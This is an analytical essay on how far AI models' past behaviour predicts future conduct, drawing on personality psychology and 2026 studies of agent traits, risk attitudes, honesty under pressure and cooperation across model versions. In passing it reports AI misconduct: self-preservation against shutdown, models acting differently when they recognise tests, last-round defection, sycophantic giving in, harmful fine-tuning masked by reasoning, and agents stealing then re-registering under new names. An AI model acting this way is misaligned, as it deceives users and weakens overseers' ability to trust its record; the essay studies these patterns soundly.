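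Two studies come closer to international politics. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) swapped the countries in 79 descriptions of incidents, such as a military aircraft entering another country's airspace, and asked models which side had acted more justifiably. A model can favor a country in this test without explaining that country's conduct differently. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does examine explanations, distinguishing language that holds a state responsible from language that attributes an outcome to the situation. But the model is a bystander in both studies, so neither can show whether a model judges its own adversary differently.

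No test seems to have made the model a party to the conflict and varied whether the same act helped or hurt it. Payne has published his code and results, so a researcher could show a model a few turns from one of his games, presented as the conduct of an ally or an adversary, with a good or bad outcome for the model's side. The model would then explain the conduct and predict the next move. Unlike the tournament, this test should leave out the leader's personality, so that the model could judge character only from the record.

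## AI evidence: whether one model behaves alike in different settings

GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint when its games had a deadline, but this finding covers only one tendency in one kind of game. To learn how well a model's past behavior predicts its behavior in new settings, researchers have to test each of many models in many settings. Psychologists did this with people long before anyone did it with AI systems, and their results started a dispute over whether people have stable traits at all.

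### Traits and situations in people

In 1929 the psychologist Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He had daily records of their behavior, including how much each boy talked at the table and how much time each spent working or playing alone. If some boys were extraverts, the ones who talked most at meals should also have been the most sociable elsewhere. Newcomb measured this with a correlation, which is 1 when scores in two situations match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was about 0.14. If the scores followed a bell curve, the more sociable of two boys in one situation would also be the more sociable in another about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

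Other researchers got similar results for decades. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) looks back on the dispute over his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, which reviewed this evidence. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality. The most popular reply, associated with Seymour Epstein, was that a single act is a poor measure of a person. For example, a shy person may talk all evening because an old friend is there. As W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* explains, such variations tend to cancel out over many occasions, so a person's average behavior is easier to predict than their behavior at any one moment.

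Averaging conduct over many situations improves prediction a lot, but there is a limit to how well it can predict a single act. Suppose conduct in any two situations correlates at 0.14. A person's average over 20 situations then correlates at 0.77 with their average over 20 others, but at only 0.33 with their conduct in one new situation. No number of observations can raise that second figure above 0.37, the square root of 0.14. This limit matters much more to a government in a crisis, which has to predict one act, than to someone choosing a roommate, who will live with the average.

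Mischel accepts that averages are useful but objects that they lose information. He imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If both keep this up, each has a stable disposition, but their averages don't show the difference between them.

Mischel and Peake observed college students' conscientiousness in places like the classroom, the dormitory and the library, and found signs of such patterns. A student's conduct differed a lot from one kind of situation to another but was stable within each kind. Students whose conduct was more stable within each kind of situation believed they were more consistent, regardless of how much it varied between kinds. Someone who has watched a rival behave the same way in ten similar border disputes could likewise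 mistake that stability for a general trait.

### Working style in 80 models

Researchers who study AI agents have borrowed two measures from this work. *Split-half reliability* measures steadiness within one setting. Researchers randomly divide each model's runs on a task into two halves and check whether the models that score high in one half also score high in the other. *Cross-situational consistency* measures how much the differences between actors in one setting recur in another, so researchers compare models' scores on one task with their scores on a different task. A habit can be steady within each setting without carrying over to others. For example, one model might always plan more than others when it repairs software but less when it answers customers.

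Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied both measures to 27,803 trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents at work. They first collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. They then discarded unsuitable records and kept at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness.

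They measured 318 features of each trajectory. Of these, 211 concerned actions, such as how often an agent planned or what it did after checking a result, and 107 concerned its choice of words. They then subtracted the average effect of each task and harness, so that a model would not look careful just because it had worked on tasks that call for care. A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait:

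| Test | Minimum | Features remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Steady within a task | Split-half reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistent across tasks | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Different between models | 10 percent of the remaining variation lies between models | 79 |

A third of the features that were steady within a task did not carry over to other tasks, even though the minimum correlation for carrying over was only 0.3. Zhao and colleagues chose that minimum because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed it. At 0.3, a model that scores higher than another on a feature in one task will also score higher in a second task about 60 percent of the time. Many features exceeded the minimum, including the share of an agent's actions that were planning, at 0.52, and use of the word "we", at 0.71. A correlation of 0.71 would keep two models in the same order about 75 percent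 of the time. But these correlations are between averages of many runs, so a single run would predict behavior on another task less well.

The 79 features fall into six groups, which Zhao and colleagues call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. These traits describe working style, and none measures honesty or hostility, though some of the names suggest moral character. A model scores high on "responsible", for example, if it often writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", so an agent that politely cheated a supplier could score high.

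The action labels are also unreliable, a problem the word counts do not have. Another AI model assigned the labels, and its agreement with a human on the 56 steps they both labeled was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random errors would mostly hide real consistency, but if the labeling model mistook a certain writing style for planning, it could also have created false consistency.

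Models' answers about themselves don't reliably predict how they behave. Zhao and colleagues compared the six traits with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire and found an average correlation of 0.11, ignoring sign. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In people, the corresponding figure is around 0.30. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap when they gave 25 models about 2,300 situations in which a user wants advice. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option.

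### Caution, kindness and honesty

An adversary's attitude to risk is a better guide to its likely conduct in a crisis than its vocabulary. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in an unseen wind, ranking patients by urgency, and dividing money among investments. In each task the player rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed its decisions on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They could distinguish a player that accepts risk from one that fails to notice it by comparing decisions made at the same danger rating.

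Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious with patients and money. Dropping one model after seeing the results makes the agreement look stronger than it is, but if the rankings were random, some five of the six models would agree perfectly at most about once in 2,400 tries. Caution therefore seems to carry over between tasks for most of these models, though someone who had seen only Grok 4's medical decisions would have wrongly expected it to fly cautiously.

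Grok 4 had already been less consistent than the other models. When it rated patients as being in similar danger, it made its most common decision only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 91 percent for the others. Sun and colleagues scored the drone task by how often the pilot corrected for drift instead of pressing forward. That depends partly on skill, so the task may not measure caution alone. One aspect of risk-taking also did not carry over between tasks for the group as a whole, since the models that reacted most sharply to rising danger in one were often not the ones that did so in another.

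*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) comes closest to testing honesty and hostility. The researchers tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that made good conduct difficult. In one, a user who claims to have run a startup program presses the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores for each of 37 behaviors, including flattery, strategic deception and the protection of private information.

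On average, a model's scores on two different behaviors correlated at 0.54, and a single factor accounted for 60 percent of the variation. A model that resisted flattery better than its competitors was usually also less deceptive. Self-preservation was the exception, with scores almost unrelated to the general factor, so a good record on honesty is little help in predicting whether a model would resist a shutdown.

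The general factor may reflect the models' capabilities or training rather than a moral trait. It correlated at 0.72 with a measure of capabilities, which could therefore account for about half of the differences between models on this factor. Developers that train hard against one kind of misconduct probably train against others too. Human raters mostly agreed with Claude's scores, but they seldom identified the same faults. Each of the 37 scores averages about 24 scenarios, so the results do not show that a single lie predicts a single leak of private data.

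Claude Sonnet 4 ranked fourth of the 24 models and passed 80 percent of the scenarios. In Payne's nuclear games, its actions matched its signals at low levels of escalation but usually went beyond them at higher ones. An opponent who had relied on its good record as an assistant would have been badly surprised, although bluffing in a war game that rewards escalation is not the same as deceiving a user.

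### Instructions, stray details and lines of reasoning

When a company builds an agent, the instructions it gives the model can matter more than which model it chooses. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gave each of five models five personas, one neutral and four that told the model to be utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate. The 25 agents answered questions and judged one another's answers without knowing which agent had written them. The researchers turned these judgments into a trust score for each agent. The persona explained 79 percent of the variance in the scores, and the model the other 21 percent.

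Chang and colleagues reasonably take the 21 percent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist under different instructions. But a supplier who knows only which model an agent runs on is missing most of what shaped its score. The 21 percent also depends on which personas were used. Five similar personas would have raised it, and including a ruthless negotiator would probably have lowered it.

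Zhao and colleagues found stable traits after subtracting the average effects of tasks and harnesses, while Chang and colleagues left the effects of the personas in. Both findings can be true, because instructions can change every model's behavior a great deal and still leave the models in roughly the same order. A company choosing between models for one job can use that order, but a rival facing an unknown agent also needs to know the agent's instructions.

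Even the models' ranking changes somewhat with the questions. Chang and colleagues also scored five models for kindness on three sets of scenarios: questions from Reddit, moral dilemmas, and requests that volunteers had typed to a chatbot. The correlations between scores on different sets range from 0.44 to 0.76. Grok 4 ranked fourth on the Reddit questions and a close second on the chatbot requests. In a comparison of eight models, it ranked sixth for kindness, although it had given itself a perfect score.

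Irrelevant details can also affect a model's choices. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed a short passage about something like a picnic or a foul smell before a moral choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant passages lowered it too, so a large part of the effect came from adding any passage at all. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the models' probability of choosing the right action by a little over 10 points at most.

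Three of the four models Shaw and colleagues tested were small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no reliable change when it judged other people's conduct. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) also found that more capable models were steadier. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

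Some questions asked for a probability, and others presented the same decision in different words. A model might be told that it should order a test if the chance of disease was above one in three, that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as a needless test, or that the test was a bet paying two to one. All three imply the same choice. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number, its degree of belief that the patient was sick, and then used that number to predict its other answers.

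For the most capable models, a rule fitted to decisions in two of the fields predicted decisions in the third very well, and the same was true across the three wordings. Weaker models were less predictable and often required more certainty before acting when the decision was a bet. But the instructions had told the models when to act, and the researchers already had other answers about the same case. The capable models consistently applied instructions to their apparent beliefs, which either an honest or a dishonest agent could do.

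Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Advice is steadier than these probabilities. Taubenfeld and colleagues put each situation to a model 20 times, and in most situations it recommended the same course in more than 90 percent of its answers, even where people were evenly divided. The two findings are compatible, because a model's estimate can move from 0.70 to 0.85 without changing its recommendation.

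A model's steady advice may reveal little about that model. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families and found that, on average, at least 83 percent of the answers agreed. If nearly every model would recommend the same thing, the recommendation reveals little about one model's disposition, just as mobilizing an army reveals little about a government if any government would have mobilized.

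### A test is a situation too

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, including the trajectories that Zhao and colleagues call real-world data, which come from benchmark runs. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, the test is one of the circumstances that shape its conduct. Training may have given the model one set of habits for prompts that look like tests and another for everything else, without the model plotting anything.

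In the experiment in which 20 models judged whether to start a war, their judgments changed when the instructions presented the question as a test of alignment. Researchers can make tests harder to recognize. Chang and colleagues did not tell the models that anyone would judge their answers, and Petrova and Burden had people rate the plausibility of their scenarios. The raters gave them 3.9 out of 5, so a model could still notice something odd. Petrova and Burden also scored conduct related to evaluation awareness, and nearly every model did very well. But those scenarios were tests too, so the scores cannot show what the models do when they think nobody is checking.

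### How many observations a forecast needs

A few observations are enough to predict a model's next answer to the same question. If the model gives one recommendation 90 percent of the time, a single answer will match the next one 82 percent of the time. The most common of several answers will match the next one about 90 percent of the time.

Forecasts across tasks need more. If *v* is the share of the variation in a feature that lies between models, then the average of *n* runs has a reliability of

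*nv* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*v*).

Reliability here means the correlation one would expect between two such averages. The shares that Zhao and colleagues report imply these numbers of runs:

| Feature | Share of variation between models | Runs for a reliability of 0.7 | Runs for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 49 percent | 3 | 10 |
| Share of actions that are planning | 24 percent | 8 | 29 |
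| A feature that barely qualified | 10 percent | 21 | 81 |

An observer with a few dozen runs, from a mixture of tasks like those being forecast, can say fairly well how a model tends to work compared with other models. The same approach probably works for caution, and for general good conduct in conversations like those that Petrova and Burden tested, though the evidence covers fewer models and the exceptions are more serious. These forecasts describe a model's average behavior, and a single act may depend on the model's instructions or on the line of reasoning it happens to follow.

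Rare and harmful acts are the hardest to predict. If a model would misbehave in 1 percent of runs, about 5 percent of the time it would complete 300 independent runs without misbehavior. After 300 clean runs, an observer can be fairly confident that the rate in that setting is below 1 percent. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the model recognized 270 of the 300 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 10 percent.

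Repeating a test under the same conditions doesn't show how an agent will act under different ones. To learn how it will act under a deadline, with more at stake or under a different employer's instructions, an observer has to vary those conditions in the tests. Another 300 nuclear games without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2's restraint look more certain without showing how it would act under a deadline.

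## AI evidence: whether a record carries over to a new version

Developers replace their models every few months, so a customer who has dealt with one AI agent for a year may have dealt with several models. Whether the agent's record still helps predict its behavior depends on what stayed the same between models.

### What a record belongs to

A record applies most securely to a particular set of weights, because a model with fixed weights keeps whatever tendencies it had. But few outsiders can check a commercial model's weights. They see a name, and the developer can change the model behind it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The name was the same, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed.

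A changed model may also pass the tests that the old one passed. Kaplan further trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior on his test questions matched that of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Anyone who relied on a clean record with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would have been misled.

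A customer may care more about the agent than about the model inside it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat an agent's identity, memory and code as the parts that last, and the model as replaceable. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its memory and the list of its past tasks. They do not claim that it behaved the same afterward. They also note that two copies of an agent on different servers would have the same name and history, so neither could show that it is the original's true continuation.

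When a state changes leaders, its treaties, army and officials remain, much as an AI agent's memory and instructions remain when its model is replaced. But a new leader usually has to work with officials and voters who resist sudden changes, whereas a new model immediately takes over all of the agent's decisions.

People may also credit the record to the developer, reasoning that a company that trained one trustworthy model can train another. Researchers can test this by comparing a developer's successive models in the same situations.

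### Cooperation in successive models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games across 51,906 trials. Ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several in which players share a resource, measured cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. Affonso labeled the choices with neutral letters so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the models.

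The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did. Still, in his published rates, the developer accounts for only about 36 percent of the variation among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the rest is variation between models from the same company.

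In some model families, cooperation rates changed a great deal over successive generations. Affonso reports that OpenAI's fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The rates for Anthropic's four frontier models, its larger and more capable ones, all stayed between 69.0 and 71.5 percent.

The OpenAI series exaggerates the effect of generation because it starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano, which is smaller. Within the GPT-4.1 generation alone, the Mini cooperated 38.5 percent of the time and the Nano 15.1 percent. A fairer comparison matches each model with the next one tested in the same line:

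| Earlier and later model | Earlier rate (%) | Later rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3 | 38.5 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 38.5 | 6.3 | −32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1 | 1.5 | −13.6 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3 | 53.7 | 23.0 | −30.7 |
| GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 23.0 | 48.4 | +25.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash | 8.3 | 28.5 | +20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 28.5 | 56.8 | +28.3 |
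| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 35.7 | −20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0 | 70.9 | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4 | 71.5 | +1.1 |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative. Its large models did too at first, but then mostly recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, while its Pro models became less so. Neither company shows a trend that an observer could safely extend to its next release.

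The evidence that Anthropic's models have stable rates covers only one step, from version 4.5 to 4.6. But GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro were also small version changes, and the rates for those models moved by more than 20 points.

Affonso wrongly writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. By his own figures, defection rose from about 50 to 94 percent, which is slightly less than double. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

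The rates also depend on whom each model played. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, while the 16 others, mostly cheaper models, also played one another. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with only 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 5.1 percent after one defected. These figures imply that if Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51 percent of those rounds instead of 37, which would close nearly half of the gap between the two models.

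This correction may go too far, because tit for tat defects only against a player that has just defected. Like an aggressive state that provokes its neighbors, a model can cause some of the circumstances it responds to. The comparisons in the table have less of this problem because each pair faced the same kinds of opponents.

### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate in round 9, 54 and 56 percent of the time. In round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Opus cooperated 57 percent of the time and Gemini never did. An opponent could have learned little about this difference from the first nine rounds, as with the early fights in Kreps and Wilson's model.

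Affonso suggests that Gemini cooperates to build a reputation and then exploits it, while Opus treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself. He allows that Opus may instead not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game. The explanation makes no difference to an opponent in the last round, but it would matter for predicting what Opus will do in a new kind of game, because cooperation might carry over better if Opus values it than if Opus only failed to reason backward.

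Cooperation in the last round, when betrayal is safest, did not always change along with the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro overall, and its last-round cooperation fell to zero. But Claude Sonnet's average hardly moved between versions 4.5 and 4.6, while its last-round cooperation rose from 32 to 59 percent, a change that someone who checked only the averages would have missed.

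### How far to discount a predecessor's record

Suppose a supplier has dealt for a year with an agent whose model cooperates 70 percent of the time, and the agent's owner has just replaced the model with its successor. The supplier could predict that the successor will also cooperate 70 percent of the time, or could ignore the predecessor and predict the average of all 25 models, about 39 percent. For the ten pairs in the table, either method would have been wrong by an average of about 19 points.

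A forecast can combine the two:

forecast = 39 + *w* × (predecessor's rate − 39).

The weight *w* is 1 if the supplier trusts the old record completely and 0 if it ignores the record. A least-squares fit to the ten pairs gives a *w* of about 0.6. This reduces the predecessor's distance from the average by 40 percent, so the supplier should expect the new model to cooperate about 58 percent of the time. The typical error would still be about 20 points, so a rate of 40 or 75 percent would not be surprising.

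The two Claude pairs have a large effect on this weight. Without them, it falls to about 0.25 and the forecast falls to 47 percent. A supplier that knows the agent runs on a large Claude model has some reason to trust the old record more than that, but the evidence for doing so comes from a single version step. In the experiment on Countries A and B, readers kept nearly two-thirds of a country's record when its leader changed. That would be about right for all ten pairs but far too much for the OpenAI and Google models alone.

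The supplier can soon improve on the forecast by watching the successor. A typical model's cooperation varied between Affonso's trials with a standard deviation of about 35 points, while the forecast has an error of about 20 points. After about three games (35² / 20² ≈ 3), the supplier should give the successor's own record as much weight as the forecast, and after twelve games four times as much. If the successor cooperates 30 percent of the time in twelve games, the supplier should lower its estimate from 58 to about 36 percent. This assumes that the successor's cooperation varies as much between games as it did between Affonso's trials.

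### Families that write alike

Models from the same family often sound alike, which can make a new version seem more familiar than it is. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts. They used another model to turn each answer into numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how far apart the models' answers were. For 21 of the 32 models, the closest other model came from the same family, compared with about five expected if family made no difference.

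On a second measure, based on the overall pattern of each model's answers rather than prompt-by-prompt matches, only 14 models had a same-family neighbor. Families have also been growing more alike, so wording is becoming a weaker clue to a model's origin.

This clustering is weak evidence about strategic conduct. The prompts came from 13 sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and none involved a rival or a temptation to cheat. Even in a game, two models could write nearly identical paragraphs about trust and fairness and differ only in the letter that stands for cooperating or defecting. A measure based on the whole text would place them close together, although one cooperated and the other defected.

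Claude models come close to this in Affonso's games. Their written reasoning formed a tight cluster that included both Haiku and Opus, but after an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) offers a useful way to separate style from conduct. Parikh tested 38 models in short conversations in which a user pressed them to give in. For example, one user insisted that 5 × 9 = 54, and another begged for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for models released since mid-2025.

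Newer models gave in less often than older ones, while the way a model refused or gave in depended partly on its developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and suggest an alternative. Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. A customer who knows the developer can guess how a refusal will sound, but needs to know the release to estimate how likely a refusal is. Newer models differ from older ones in both size and training, so Parikh's comparison can't show which of these made them firmer.

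In another of Parikh's tests, two model families reversed their behavior between versions. He asked models to choose between two reasonable options, sometimes adding "right?" to suggest the answer the user wanted. When he added the word, the earliest GPT model he tested agreed 4 points more often, and the latest agreed 28 points less often. For Claude, the change was from 7 points more to 32 points less. An observer who used the earliest models to predict how the latest would respond to the suggestion would have gotten the direction wrong.

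Training can also change a model's habits between versions with similar names. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models to name one thing in each of 96 categories. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only seven.

### The same agent with a different model

When a company changes the model inside an agent, it usually keeps the agent's instructions and memory, hoping these will keep its conduct the same. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They gave each model the same persona, an office assistant for whom rules are "non-negotiable", and the same three memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners.

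The agents then faced decisions in 12 regulated fields. Kang and colleagues first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented a case, and finally argued against its decision. They ran three more versions of the test, one with a fresh start, one without the persona and memories, and one with an added instruction to stay the same despite a recent change of "backend infrastructure". The four versions totaled 5,760 runs, and a separate model judged the answers.

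| Model | Compliance with persona and memories (%) | Compliance without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| GLM | 93.8 | 94.0 |

With the persona and memories, Gemma complied 3.3 points more often than GLM and 2.5 points more often than DeepSeek. Kang and colleagues report both differences as significant and found no significant difference between GLM and DeepSeek. But both differences are small, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction for three comparisons, the 2.5-point difference would no longer be significant and the 3.3-point difference would be borderline.

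Still, a small difference in compliance can mean a large difference in violations. Gemma broke the rules in 2.9 percent of cases and GLM in 6.2 percent, so if both figures are accurate, a company that switched from Gemma to GLM would have about twice as many violations. Asking the agent beforehand would not have revealed this, because in every run, whichever model it used, it said it was strongly committed to following the rules.

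All three models complied more than 90 percent of the time even without the memories, so their similar compliance rates don't show that the memories carried the agent's good conduct from one model to the next. The persona and memories clearly changed only Gemma's compliance, raising it from the lowest of the three to the highest. The instruction to stay the same had no clear effect on any model. Different models respond differently to the same files, so an agent's files may preserve its history without preserving the conduct that produced it.

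Kang and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so an agent with thousands of memories from its own work might stay more consistent. They also switched between models from different developers. Replacing a model with its own successor might change less, although Affonso's results give no assurance of that.

The software around a model can also affect an agent's behavior, even when the model stays the same. In Parikh's tests of coding agents, a user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own software, and in all six when it ran in a different program. Six replies in each program are too few to measure the difference well, but the result is a reason not to attribute an agent's whole record to its model.

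### Starting again under a new name

An agent can also stay the same but change its name to escape a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a mathematical model of markets for AI agents, in which an agent earns more business as its ratings improve and its record grows longer. In each period it can work honestly for a fee or steal part of what its customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it loses some or all of its reputation and starts again from a worse position.

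Suppose, using some of the model's own numbers, that an agent handles $100 of business per period, earns a fee of $6 and could steal $70. If it values each period 90 percent as much as the one before, its future fees are worth 6 / (1 − 0.90) = $60, so it gains more by stealing. If it is more patient and the figure is 95 percent, the fees are worth $120, which is more than it could steal, so it does better to stay honest.

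A better record does not deter the impatient agent. With ten times the business it could steal $700, and would give up fees worth only $600. When reputations change slowly, the temptation to steal grows with reputation whenever

share it can steal > fee rate / (1 − discount factor),

where the discount factor is the 0.90 or 0.95 in the example. Customers who entrust more to an agent because of its long clean record may be making that record less reliable.

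Now suppose the patient agent can take a new name and quickly win back half of its old business. Stealing brings $70 at once, and honest work under the new name is worth another $57, for a total of $127. Staying honest is worth $120, so stealing pays better unless the new name costs more than $7 to set up. Concern for its reputation therefore kept this agent honest only as long as rebuilding that reputation was slow or expensive.

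Records are also less informative to customers when agents can easily change names. Agents with bad records have the most reason to do so, so the market will seem to contain mostly good agents and new ones, and some of the new ones will be cheats under new names. Honest newcomers then have trouble finding work because customers can't tell them apart from the cheats.

A persistent identity would stop an agent from hiding its bad record, but that might not be enough to deter it from cheating. Gatta and colleagues compared an agent that keeps its damaged identity with one that has to start over. Stealing was generally more attractive to the agent that kept its identity, because its long history still brought in some business. A persistent identity is therefore a stronger deterrent if customers stop dealing with an agent that has cheated.

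The identity also has to lead to someone who can be held responsible. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It gives each agent a lasting identifier but doesn't require a verified person or company behind it. An owner could abandon one registered agent and register another.

Markets can also require a deposit that the agent loses if it steals. If the impatient agent had to put up $20 for every $100 of business, stealing would bring only $50. Its honest fees would still be worth about $54, after allowing 3 percent per period for the cost of tying up the deposit, so honesty would be slightly more profitable if the agent had nothing to gain from a new name. A deposit works through present interests, the kind of evidence Press thinks leaders rely on, and can restrain even an agent with no record. But Gatta and colleagues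 find that larger deposits make honest work less profitable and so reduce the effort an honest agent puts into it.

All of this assumes that the agent weighs its future income, but the model running it may not, even if its owner does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of last rounds, when it had nothing further to gain, and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even in the first round, when doing so might have benefited it later. Changing the incentives may therefore affect the behavior of agents like these less than replacing the model.

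A persistent identity cannot prevent that kind of change. If an agent upgraded from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini under the same registered name, its customers would see the record of a model that cooperated 38.5 percent of the time but deal with one that cooperated 6.3 percent of the time. A registry could reduce the problem by listing the model version, instructions and software behind each entry. Customers could then give full weight to entries from the current combination and discount the rest.
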